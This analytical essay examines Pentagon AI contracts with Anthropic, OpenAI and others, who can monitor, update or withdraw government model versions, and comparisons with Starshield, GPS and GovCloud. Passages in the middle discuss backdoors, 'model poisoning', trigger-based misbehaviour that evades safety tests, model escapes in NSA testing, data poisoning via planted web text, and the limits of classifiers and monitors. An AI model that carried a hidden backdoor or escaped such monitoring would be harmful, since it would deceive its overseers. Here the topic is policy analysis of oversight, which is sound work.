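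If a model picks a target and an officer has a few seconds to approve it, one could argue that the model didn't direct the weapon "independently". Altman also wrote that the Pentagon already "reflects" OpenAI's principles in law and policy. If the contract's limits only restate those rules, they add little to "all lawful use".

Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that existing laws have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. OpenAI's head of national security said the company meant the contract to refer to the law as it stood at signing. That would protect OpenAI from later changes to the rules, but only if the Pentagon reads the contract the same way.

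After a public backlash, OpenAI announced additions to the agreement on 2 March. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI said the Pentagon had confirmed that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a separate agreement. This safeguard is more useful than a general promise about surveillance, because it is much easier to tell which agency is using a model than whether a particular search counts as "mass" surveillance.

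OpenAI also kept some technical control, including the right to run its own classifiers. It argued that this is a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's approach of relying mainly on a usage policy. OpenAI may therefore have kept more practical control than Anthropic had, even though its terms gave the military broader permission.

Google has published less about its terms. According to press reports, they allow "any lawful government purpose" and require Google to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If the reports are right, the filter requirement could matter more than the permission, because Google would also have to stop its filters from blocking the uses it had permitted.

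The Pentagon's announcement of the May 2026 agreements with eight companies uses the phrase "lawful operational use". Oracle (2026), one of the eight, says its agreement is for "lawful use". Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether "operational" narrows the permitted uses.

| Developer | Permission, in the words made public | Limits made public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Uses in a policy written for the military | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare |
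| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Model must not independently direct autonomous weapons; no domestic mass surveillance; separate agreement needed for agencies such as the NSA |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose", according to press reports | Contract not published |
| xAI | "All lawful use", according to Michael | None in the Pentagon's announcements |
| The eight companies in the May agreements | "Lawful operational use" | None in the Pentagon's announcement |

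### Should a supplier have a say?

The Pentagon's best argument is accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody elects Anthropic's chief executive. It also isn't obvious why a software company should get to approve targets when a missile manufacturer doesn't. If each supplier added its own limits, a commander using several AI models would have to follow several sets of company rules and guess how each company would interpret them in a crisis.

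Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The appeals court had the same concern. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, Reuters reported.

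Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" permits too much. The Pentagon regularly buys commercial data that includes Americans' personal information, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth (Warren, 2026). Turning millions of people's location records into individual profiles used to require more analysts than any agency could employ. A model could do it cheaply, and buying the data would be just as legal as before.

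The law also places few limits on autonomous weapons. Warren writes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using them in war. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon wrote that directive, decides what "appropriate" means and can revise it, so a contract that only requires the military to follow the directive doesn't restrict it very much.

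A supplier can also know things about its product that the buyer doesn't. An aircraft maker can warn that a plane isn't safe above a certain altitude without being accused of trying to control the air force. Anthropic's case against autonomous warfare is largely a warning of this kind, because the company trained Claude and thinks it would make too many mistakes. If that is the whole objection, it should weaken as models improve, and military testers could check whether it still holds.

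The ban on mass surveillance depends more on values. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect too much, but it would presumably still object if Claude did the job perfectly. An AI company has no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have, but it doesn't need any to turn down a sale, just as a printing firm may refuse to print leaflets it dislikes.

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. They still disagree about whether a company may attach conditions when it sells to the military. The Pentagon is entitled to refuse those conditions, but calling the seller a security threat is much harder to justify, especially since Hegseth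 told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

Opinion among people with military experience was also divided. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. They did not necessarily agree with Anthropic's limits, since someone could dislike the limits and still think the designation was an abuse of power.

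### Would a separate version have settled it?

Anthropic already had a government version of Claude when the dispute began. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025, under its own usage policy. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Before March 2026, the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain risk from the company.

A separate version did help with one problem, unwanted refusals. The CDC ran into them because it was using the commercial model, and a model adapted to its work would probably have avoided them. Developers probably wrote most of the limits that annoy government users with the public in mind, and few people would object to removing them for an epidemiologist or an intelligence analyst.

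The two limits in dispute were different because Anthropic wanted them to apply to the military in particular. Another version wouldn't have changed the company's view of mass surveillance or prevented the argument over the Venezuela raid, in which the military was presumably already using a government version through Palantir.

Anthropic could have ended the dispute by letting the Pentagon write the rules for Claude Gov, which is how Musk says Starshield works. But that would have meant giving the Pentagon what it asked for. A separate version doesn't make such a concession smaller, though it does make it less embarrassing, because the company can keep strict rules for everyone else.

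Even that might not have satisfied the appeals court's majority. Katsas noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using models that "remain trapped in amber". Even if the Pentagon controlled every rule for today's Claude Gov, it would still depend on Anthropic for the next version. The same is true of any developer that trains its own models, including those that accepted "all lawful use", so the reasoning is less specific to Anthropic than the designation is.

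### What Congress has asked for

Warren wrote to Hegseth on 6 July 2026, after an earlier letter in March. She complained that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public almost no detail about the May agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked ten questions about the contracts and how the military uses the models, and requested answers within two weeks.

She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and for any differences between them. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered the other companies narrower terms that it had refused Anthropic. The answer would help show whether Anthropic lost its contract over its limits or its manner. If another company privately got similar limits, the Pentagon's claim that it needed unrestricted access would look much weaker.

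Warren's other questions concerned the gaps in the law. She asked whether the Pentagon planned to change its directive on autonomous weapons, whether it used AI to help select targets, and how it checked that the targeting information was accurate. She also asked whether it used AI on bulk data about Americans and whether the agreements allowed "incidental" collection, in which an agency gathers information about people it wasn't targeting. Finally, she asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model publicly.

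Warren was concerned by reports that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted several suppliers so that it wouldn't depend on one. Both motives are plausible, and more competition would serve either. Competition would also make it harder for any one developer to insist on limits, because the military could buy from a rival that asked for none.

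The Pentagon doesn't have to answer a letter from one senator, but Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing laws. If it banned bulk AI analysis of Americans' data, or required a person to approve each lethal strike, "any lawful use" would exclude the prohibited uses for every supplier. Anthropic would then have much less reason to insist on its own limits, and elected officials would set the rules, as the Pentagon says they should.

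## Can anyone check, change or stop a government version after delivery?

A ban on mass surveillance, whether set by contract or by Congress, does little good if nobody can tell when someone breaks it. The people who operate the computers an AI model runs on are usually best placed to detect a violation, and they can also switch the model off.

### Who holds the model

Some agencies use a model through its developer's own cloud, as ordinary customers do. The developer then keeps much the same control as it has over its public models.

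Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks by another route, a 2024 deal under which Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the secure software and cloud services that hosted it (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). Anthropic supplied the model and had no access to it afterwards.

A government can also hold the weights itself, with permission to alter them, as open-weight models already allow. No public evidence shows that a leading American developer has given the Pentagon the weights of a private model on those terms, but the Pentagon wants some of those rights. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Pentagon's August 2025 guide on intellectual property in military AI. To upgrade such systems, the Pentagon needs contractors to let it make changes "with or without their participation".

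Besides legal permission to change a model, the Pentagon would need its weights, a great deal of computing power and staff who can retrain a large model without damaging it. EdgeRunner's experiments show that an edit that removes a model's refusals can easily make it worse at other tasks.

| | Developer's own cloud | Contractor's classified cloud | Weights held by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
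| Who can see requests | Developer and agency | Agency, and the contractor if it has access | Agency |
| Who can update the model | Developer | Developer trains a new version; agency and contractor install it | Agency |
| Who can withdraw it | Developer or agency | Agency or contractor | Agency |
| Who might notice misuse | Developer's monitors and agency supervisors | Agency supervisors and perhaps the contractor | Agency supervisors |
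| Who might notice a malfunction | Developer and users | Users, who have to report it | Users |

A developer that runs its own cloud can spot malfunctions more easily, because it can see the same odd answer turn up for hundreds of customers. On a sealed network, an analyst who gets a bad answer may assume the question was badly worded, and the developer won't hear about it.

Measures that protect secrets can also destroy evidence. According to German, secure systems often erase questions and answers at the end of each session so that classified material can't leak or end up in later training. This is sensible, but an investigator who wanted to know what an officer had asked six months earlier might find no record.

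Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything. Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The public record doesn't show whether anyone in the Pentagon reviewed them, or whether the prompts were kept so the scores could be checked against them.

Some controls work without the developer. In the systems German describes, the model answers from a library of documents that matches the user's clearance. An analyst who works on Iraq can't get the names of American agents in China, because her library doesn't contain them. This prevents snooping by individuals, but not misuse that a commander has authorised, since the commander could have the relevant data put in the library.

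### What OpenAI kept for itself

OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 lies somewhere between the first two arrangements. Its models run on the Pentagon's classified network, but OpenAI says that it still operates some of the safeguards:

- **Cloud-only deployment.** The models run in data centres and not on "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device.
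- **Its own safety systems.** OpenAI does not supply models without safety training, and it runs and updates the classifiers around them. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.
- **Cleared staff.** Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

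OpenAI adds that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

These measures do more than a usage policy alone, because they give the company some way to find out what is happening. But each has gaps. The cloud-only rule limits where the model runs, not what people do with its answers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) points out that cloud networks can run automated decision-making systems, although they also make a system easier to cut off. A model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a drone by radio. The rule also does not restrict surveillance, which is mostly done in data centres.

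Classifiers can miss misuse too. Suppose an analyst asks the model to group a million phone locations by where each phone spends the night. The classifier can detect that this is location data, but probably not whether the phones belong to Americans or who approved the search. An agency could also split the job into many small requests, none of which looks like mass surveillance.

OpenAI's cleared staff can check only what the Pentagon lets them see. Intelligence agencies share secrets on a need-to-know basis, so an engineer with a top secret clearance may still know nothing about a particular operation. OpenAI hasn't said how many cleared staff it has, or whether "in the loop" means that they review real requests or just advise on the system. If one of them found a breach, they couldn't legally describe it to the public, or perhaps even to most of their managers.

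OpenAI would have to be fairly sure of its facts before taking a step as drastic as ending the contract. It would also consider what happened to Anthropic.

### How much could Anthropic see?

Accounts conflict on how much Anthropic can see of its models' use in classified work. In February 2026 one person familiar with the talks told Axios that checking afterwards how the military had used a model was "the whole game", and doubted Anthropic's claim that it could see enough to be comfortable with every use. Another said that Anthropic could see how its models were used and was confident the Pentagon was following Anthropic's policies.

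But a month later, Anthropic told judges that it couldn't view the Pentagon's prompts or directly see how the department used Claude, and that it had no technical means of enforcing its policy there. The government did not rebut this.

The account Anthropic gave in court is more reliable, because it was given under oath and fits the way Palantir and Amazon hosted the model. But each account also suited the company at the time, since it needed its two limits to look meaningful during the negotiations and needed to look incapable of interfering in court.

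Both accounts could be partly true if "visibility" meant talking to people. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in the Venezuela raid, which is what someone without access to logs would do. A company can learn a fair amount by talking to its partners, but they are unlikely to mention anything they know it would object to.

Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. The Pentagon could presumably have broken either ban without Anthropic noticing, which makes its insistence on removing them more striking. Perhaps its lawyers took the contract seriously, or officials objected to the bans in principle.

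### Could a supplier disable Claude during a battle?

In his memo of 2 March, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also described the risks of hidden backdoors and of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On 17 March he told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

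Three days later Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, replied in a court declaration. "Anthropic has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working," he wrote, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). He said that Claude can't drift, because a deployed model's weights don't change by themselves, and that Anthropic has no connection to the copy on the classified network. He also said that Anthropic can't send a small update as a software company would. It has to train a whole new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud host test before deciding whether to install it.

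Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, dropped the claim about a shutdown and discussed only the danger of new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would hide something harmful in a later version of Claude.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this change as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor. She also said that many suppliers of military software could try to slip something unwanted into an update, and that the government had given no reason to think Anthropic would.

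The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon. In the ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Anthropic's power to shape each new version of Claude, not on the existence of a remote switch. At the hearing in May, he had told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He was more interested in Claude's unpredictability. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add new limits later.

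Michael's original fear was wrong, or at least nobody produced evidence for it. The fear about new versions is better founded. Researchers have trained models that pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data, and a hostile developer could do that on purpose. But a buyer can decline an update and keep the old version while it investigates. The Pentagon faces the same danger with every developer of large models, because nobody can yet inspect a large model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

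A model can also fail its users during an operation without anyone interfering. If Anthropic trained Claude in 2025 to refuse a request, Claude may refuse it at a critical moment in 2026. The remedy is testing, and whether the supplier is friendly makes little difference.

OpenAI's agreement makes the Pentagon's position look odd. If OpenAI runs the classifiers and can update them, it could presumably tighten one during an operation and block requests that worked the day before. That is close to the power Michael accused Anthropic of having, and the Pentagon agreed to it in the same week. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, as Swingle's argument implies. The contract may also restrict such changes in a part OpenAI hasn't published.

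### Checks inside government

The Pentagon does most of the checking because the developer is shut out. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, it and the cloud host give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the model's answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests and only responds to feedback. The tests apply directly to general-purpose models, but the results are secret.

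Testing finds common faults well but often misses rare ones. One of Axios' sources worried about a one-in-a-million chance that a model does something unpredictable. Testers who try 10,000 prompts have about a 1% chance of seeing such a fault, and they would need roughly three million prompts for a 95% chance. GenAI.mil users sent tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, enough for the fault to appear dozens of times.

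The NSA's tests for GenAI.mil, which a former official described to Nextgov/FCW, check for break-ins and escapes, so a model that gives bad advice could still pass. A model escapes if it uses its tools to reach files, networks or accounts that it isn't supposed to touch.

The main rule on weapons is Directive 3000.09 of January 2023. It requires "appropriate" human judgment and, as OpenAI's contract notes, rigorous testing in realistic conditions for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Whether it covers a general-purpose model depends on what the model is connected to. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in March 2026 that Claude was not connected to "effectors", meaning it couldn't launch anything. A model that only summarises reports or suggests targets to an officer is probably outside the directive's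 testing rules, even if the officer nearly always accepts its suggestions.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation, which checks whether new military equipment works in realistic conditions, to cut about half its staff. The office deals mainly with large weapons programmes, so the cut probably matters more for an AI-guided drone than for a chatbot. But it came shortly before the Pentagon began buying general-purpose models on a large scale, when more testers would have been useful.

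Pentagon regulations make the under secretary for intelligence responsible for assessing supply-chain risks. Michael told the court that his own office had taken over this job for AI after reorganisations in 2025. He therefore wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic while he was negotiating with the company, and Lin ruled that this broke the regulations. An assessment is less reliable when its author is also trying to close a deal with the supplier.

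The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate any programme in the department, including classified uses of AI. Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies. The office still exists, but its next head knows that a president may remove them without much warning. Inspectors also investigate after the event, and they need records to do it.

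Congress is in a weaker position than its formal powers suggest. In her July letter, Warren also asked how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different companies' models and how it chooses one for a task. A senator on the Armed Services Committee shouldn't need to write a public letter to get answers to such basic questions. She pointed out that when the Pentagon announced the May agreements, the evidence of success it offered was the number of people using AI, which doesn't measure whether the AI's answers were right.

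### Seven months to remove Claude

The Pentagon could always stop using Claude, but it couldn't do so quickly without disrupting its own work. According to Anthropic, the military used the model for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. A senior official admitted to Axios in February that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

Replacing the model was easier than adapting what people had built around it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". But ASIS International cites a Defense One report that predicted at least three months of work, because staff would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and confirm that the replacements worked as the military expected. New models also needed security approval. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon could take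 months.

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which meant by about the start of September. The work went as follows:

- **By the summer:** Palantir's Maven system had moved to other models, according to Michael, who said in September that this had happened "months ago".
- **10 September:** Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported.
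- **5 October:** The BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. It was late because Claude was part of so many systems, according to a Korean account of the story by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

It took about seven months, and the Pentagon missed its deadline by roughly five weeks. That is quite fast for a large bureaucracy in the middle of a war. It isn't clear whether the October report also covers the NSA's experimental use of Mythos.

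Some of the harm from replacing Claude is harder to measure. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Michael said the transition had "been great", but he had a strong interest in saying so. One official told Vincent that he paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. His complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, which he said didn't connect to his inbox or let him build agents, so it doesn't prove that the replacement models are worse.

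The next removal could be harder. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as more of a chatbot than an agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by itself. The Pentagon says that staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, but this is hard to reconcile with the official's complaint, and many of them may be little more than saved instructions. If real agents take over routine work such as ordering spare parts, replacing the model will mean testing each of those jobs again. The supplier would then have influence even without a kill switch, because it could decline to provide the next version and leave the Pentagon to choose between an ageing model and another long migration.

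## Do satellites and AI models differ too much for the comparison to hold?

Several writers have discussed SpaceX's satellites and military AI together, mostly because both give a private company power over soldiers. That is a narrower claim than saying the two products work alike. A satellite link and an AI model differ in at least four ways that could make Starshield a misleading precedent. GPS and government clouds are better precedents for some AI products.

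### Comparisons already in print

Lunić (2026), in *Who Holds the Switch?*, applies the concept of "switch power" to satellites, cloud computing and AI. A company has this power if its infrastructure is central to an operation, no comparable substitute exists, none could be ready in time, and the company has real discretion over access or terms. Lunić argues that Starlink met all four conditions off Crimea in 2022.

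He also mentions the Anthropic dispute, but Claude fits the conditions less well because the Pentagon found substitutes and Anthropic had no day-to-day discretion over access.

George Landrith, who runs the policy group Frontiers of Freedom, uses the comparison against Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, he asks whether people who applauded the company would also applaud Musk for drawing red lines over Starlink in Ukraine. They could consistently say no, because Anthropic's two limits were in the terms the Pentagon was already working under, while the speed cap on Starlink in Ukraine appeared overnight. Daniel Newman, who heads the technology research firm Futurum Group, says in Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) that a provider's limits "belong in the contract before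 the first terminal ships".

Gulf News' *Who controls the battlefield as AI transforms modern warfare?*, a November report from a NATO conference, uses Starshield to sum up the problem armies face with private technology, including AI. One NATO commander there said "the problem is the trust". Trust in a supplier matters for both satellites and AI, but that doesn't settle whether a satellite precedent is a good guide for AI.

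### Carrying a message and helping to write it

A satellite relays an order to bomb a bridge the same way it relays an order for food, but an AI model contributes to the decision if an officer asks it which bridge to bomb. A model's failures can also be harder to notice. When a satellite link goes down, the sender usually finds out because no reply comes back, whereas a model's wrong answer arrives on time and may look as good as a right one.

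The military already uses AI models for planning, writing reports, analysing an enemy's positions and managing personnel. *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026) quotes a sworn statement in which the Pentagon's AI chief said the government model of Grok had "tailored functionality" for these tasks. Fortune (2026) compares large language models to the military's newest warplane, and the companies that connect them to military systems to suppliers of radios and runways. In that comparison, a satellite link would be closer to the radios than to the warplane.

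If an AI model is like a warplane, the Pentagon can argue that its maker shouldn't decide how the military uses it. Wildeford calls this argument "entirely defensible", since Raytheon doesn't choose the targets for its missiles and Lockheed Martin doesn't choose the missions for its planes. But the argument applies to a product that the maker hands over and leaves alone. Newman replies that a company that runs a network every day is "part of the operation whether you want to be or not". For example, whoever set the speed cap in Ukraine could decide, without reading any messages, which interceptors could catch a Shahed.

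Newman's point makes SpaceX look more involved than some AI developers. SpaceX operates its network continuously, so it takes part in an operation by keeping the link running. Anthropic handed Claude over and couldn't see what the Pentagon did with it, but it still takes part through the way it trained the model to answer.

The claim that a network is neutral is a weak argument about who bears responsibility, but a much stronger one about what to test. No fault in Starshield will cause it to recommend the wrong village as a target, but an AI model could make that mistake. A buyer who checks a model only for security and reliability, as one might check a satellite link, will miss its most dangerous mistakes.

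### Adding protection and taking it away

Starshield adds encryption to Starlink, which protects the user from eavesdroppers. Claude Gov refuses fewer requests than the public Claude, which removes some protection for other people, such as the possible victims of an attack. An objector could fairly say that a precedent for adding safeguards is of little use in deciding whether to remove them.

However, Starshield removes a limit too, since Musk's rule against offensive action applies only to Starlink. Someone hit by a drone strike loses whatever protection the rule gave them, just as they might if an AI developer dropped its rule on weapons. And as far as outsiders know, several government versions of AI models, such as ChatGPT Gov, only add security.

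The more important difference is that some of an AI model's limits are trained into it, whereas Starlink's rule on offensive use exists only in SpaceX's terms. SpaceX can change those terms to permit offensive use without affecting how the satellites work. An AI developer can also rewrite its usage policy or loosen a classifier without changing the model, but retraining the model to refuse less can affect all its other answers. Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) traces the paradox behind the Anthropic dispute to the company's choice to build safety into the model itself. The objection that satellites and AI models differ too much is therefore strong for retrained models, but weak when the developer changes only the policy or classifier.

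### What a thief can take

Nobody can copy a satellite network. An enemy can capture terminals, but SpaceX can then cut them off. According to Lunić, Ukrainian officials said in February 2026 that SpaceX had disabled the Starlink access Russian drones depended on.

A developer can't remotely shut off stolen weights. The thief can run the model indefinitely without the classifiers that surrounded it, and can retrain it. A stolen government version may also already refuse fewer requests. Selling to governments creates more places to steal the weights from, because each isolated network needs its own copy.

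This difference shrinks if the weights never leave a guarded cloud. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 44 hours, which gives a competent security team time to notice. An insider is harder to stop, because two terabytes fits on a pocket-sized drive. A model aboard a drone would be even harder to protect, since an enemy who shot the drone down could recover the computer.

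Theft also matters less if the thief could get something similar legally. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) counts more than a dozen developers whose models are not far behind the leading ones. A stolen model may therefore give only a few months' advantage. But a few months could matter a great deal in a war, and the thief would also learn what military training had added, which no public model contains.

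*Mind the Gap* (2024) raises the opposite worry, that the civilian version endangers the military one. The paper argues that commercial models may absorb personal data that adversaries could use for intelligence and targeting, and that using these models in military systems gives attackers more ways to compromise those systems. It concludes that militaries may need to insulate their AI from commercial models altogether. For example, an enemy could plant misleading text on public websites years before a military model is trained on it. Moving the finished model to a secure building would not remove that text's influence.

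That is an argument against making a government version at all, and it has no close parallel in Starshield, because sharing satellites doesn't affect what a message says. The argument's weakness is that a military training its own model from scratch would give up the benefits of a mass-market product and might end up with a safer model that its staff avoid.

### Limits on speed and limits on purpose

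SpaceX can limit a terminal by its location, speed or account, all of which the network can measure. But whether someone is misusing an AI model often depends on what their request means and why they wrote it. The same request to list everyone who visited a building might help to find witnesses to a bombing or to track a politician's supporters.

Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it harder to tell civilian from military use, which could lead governments to misread each other and escalate by accident. A rival that learns an army has bought a million model licences can't tell whether they are for payroll or for choosing targets. It would find the purpose of hundreds of military satellites a little easier to interpret.

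Starshield's limits look precise only because speed can be measured. Altman (2026) reports in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* that the October speed cap affected critical defensive and offensive weapons alike. Musk's actual rule separates defence from attack, so it depends on purpose just as much as a ban on mass surveillance does.

A model is easier to limit than a satellite network in one respect, because a developer can use a classifier to screen requests, whereas a satellite can't read the encrypted messages it carries. A developer can also use the cruder limits that SpaceX uses, such as restricting a model to certain accounts or buildings. Porteous and Kaplan favour this kind of targeted denial for AI, including verifying customers' identities and refusing service to identified bad actors.

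Outsiders can detect a numerical limit on a satellite service more easily than a change in what an AI model will say. Ukrainian units found the approximate cut-off within about a day by flying. If a developer quietly tightened the limits on what a model would say about air defence, users might take weeks to notice and could never state the new limit as a number.

### GPS: two services from the same satellites

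The Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US Air Force began developing in the early 1970s, is a much older case of civilian and military users sharing satellites. Each satellite broadcasts a coded radio signal. A receiver generates its own copy of the code and delays it until the two match. The delay gives the signal's travel time, which the receiver multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. With distances to several satellites, the receiver can calculate its position.

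| Signal | Who can use it | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| C/A ("coarse acquisition") | Anyone | Repeats every millisecond, so a receiver can find the match quickly |
| P(Y) ("precision", encrypted) | Users the Pentagon authorises | Sent on two frequencies; repeats only every seven days |
| M-code | The military | Puts its power on either side of the civilian frequency, so jamming one need not block the other |

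In the 1990s the Pentagon feared that enemies would use GPS to guide weapons, so it deliberately made the civilian service less accurate through a feature called Selective Availability. The satellites broadcast small errors in their clocks and reported positions, and only military receivers could correct them.

A table published by the National Academies shows how much difference this made. For a typical civilian receiver, the deliberate error in measuring the distance to a satellite was 24.0 metres. The other errors were 7.0 metres from the atmosphere, 3.6 from the satellite's clock and orbit, 1.2 from reflections and 0.6 from the receiver. The squares of independent errors add, so the total was √(24.0² + 7.0² + 3.6² + 1.2² + 0.6²), or 25.3 metres. Doubling this to allow for the satellites' positions in the sky, and again to cover roughly 95% of readings, gives 101.2 metres, compared with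 16.4 for a military receiver.

Leaving out the deliberate error cuts the civilian figure to about 32 metres. The actual improvement was larger.

| Civilian accuracy | With the deliberate error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the National Academies' figures | 101 m | 32 m |
| Official prediction in 2000 | Within 100 m | Within 20 m |
| Measured at a station in Kentucky, 95% of readings | 45.0 m | 6.3 m |

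*Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* contains the official prediction, and *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* contains the measurements, made on 1 and 3 May 2000. The Kentucky station did better than an ordinary civilian receiver would have, because it used two frequencies to correct for the atmosphere. Its accuracy improved about sevenfold, compared with the "up to 10 times" President Clinton had promised in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000).

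### Why the government stopped degrading GPS

The Pentagon's restriction on the accuracy of civilian GPS had begun to hinder the troops it was meant to help. The army had only 550 of its main portable GPS receivers when the Gulf War broke out in 1991, and some soldiers asked their parents to mail them civilian ones, which cost about $3,000. By 1994 the military was using tens of thousands of civilian receivers.

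Engineers had also found a way around the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals. A receiver at a precisely known location can compare its true position with its GPS position, then broadcast the correction to other receivers nearby. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a national network of this kind, which would correct the error that another part of the government was adding.

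Meanwhile the Pentagon had learned to jam GPS in a chosen area. Selective Availability could only affect the whole world at once, according to the government's page of that name. Clinton ended it at midnight on 1 May 2000, and in 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites without it.

Porteous and Kaplan compare GPS's Selective Availability to the way Anthropic's Fable passes risky questions to a weaker model. Both make the public service worse but leave the underlying capability intact. They think such restrictions can be useful while a technology is new, but don't expect them to last. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, because one government programme controlled GPS, while AI has many developers, no single point of control and much faster progress.

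Another weakness in the analogy is that GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and can't identify who receives the signal, while an AI developer handles each request separately. The Pentagon therefore had little choice but to degrade the signal for all civilians. An AI developer can treat a hospital differently from a stranger, so it can start with the targeted limits that took decades to develop for GPS.

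### When military GPS fails

GPS has separate military and civilian signals, so one service can fail without the other. In January 2010 the Air Force installed new software in the ground stations that control GPS. The software was incompatible with between 8,000 and 10,000 of the more than 800,000 military receivers, and some of those were useless for days. The Air Force had not tested the software on the affected type of receiver before installing it. Civilian receivers had no problems, according to CBS News' *Glitch Shows How Much Military Relies on GPS*.

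Military and civilian GPS still share satellites and ground control, and a bad enough fault there could affect both. In April 2026 the Pentagon cancelled a new GPS control system that had cost about $6.27 billion. Tests had found problems that would have put both services at risk, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control System*.

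The military version of GPS has been slow to improve even though the government owns the system. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force expects to finish operational testing of M-code equipment for ships and aircraft in fiscal 2027, two decades after the first satellite with the signal was launched. Civilians who use correction services can now get better accuracy than the military does, according to the government's page on *GPS Accuracy*.

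The military signal's main advantage today is resistance to jamming. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes plans for newer satellites to concentrate the M-code signal on one region, where it would be harder to jam. GPS went from holding civilians back to giving the military extra protection, which is also what SpaceX advertises Starshield as offering.

### Government clouds: the same service behind another door

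Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has separate regions for American government work, called GovCloud. They offer services like those in its ordinary regions, but AWS keeps their buildings, networks and login systems apart, and only vetted US citizens may administer them. Accounts go only to US persons working for American organisations. AWS says the regions help customers meet rules such as export controls and the Pentagon's impact levels 4 and 5.

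AWS says GovCloud offers the "same high level of security" as its other regions. The government is mainly buying control over who may access it and who may work there. AWS also says that because it can't see what customers upload, it treats all of it as regulated data. This makes GovCloud a fairly neutral carrier and a poor precedent for anyone who wants the supplier to watch for misuse.

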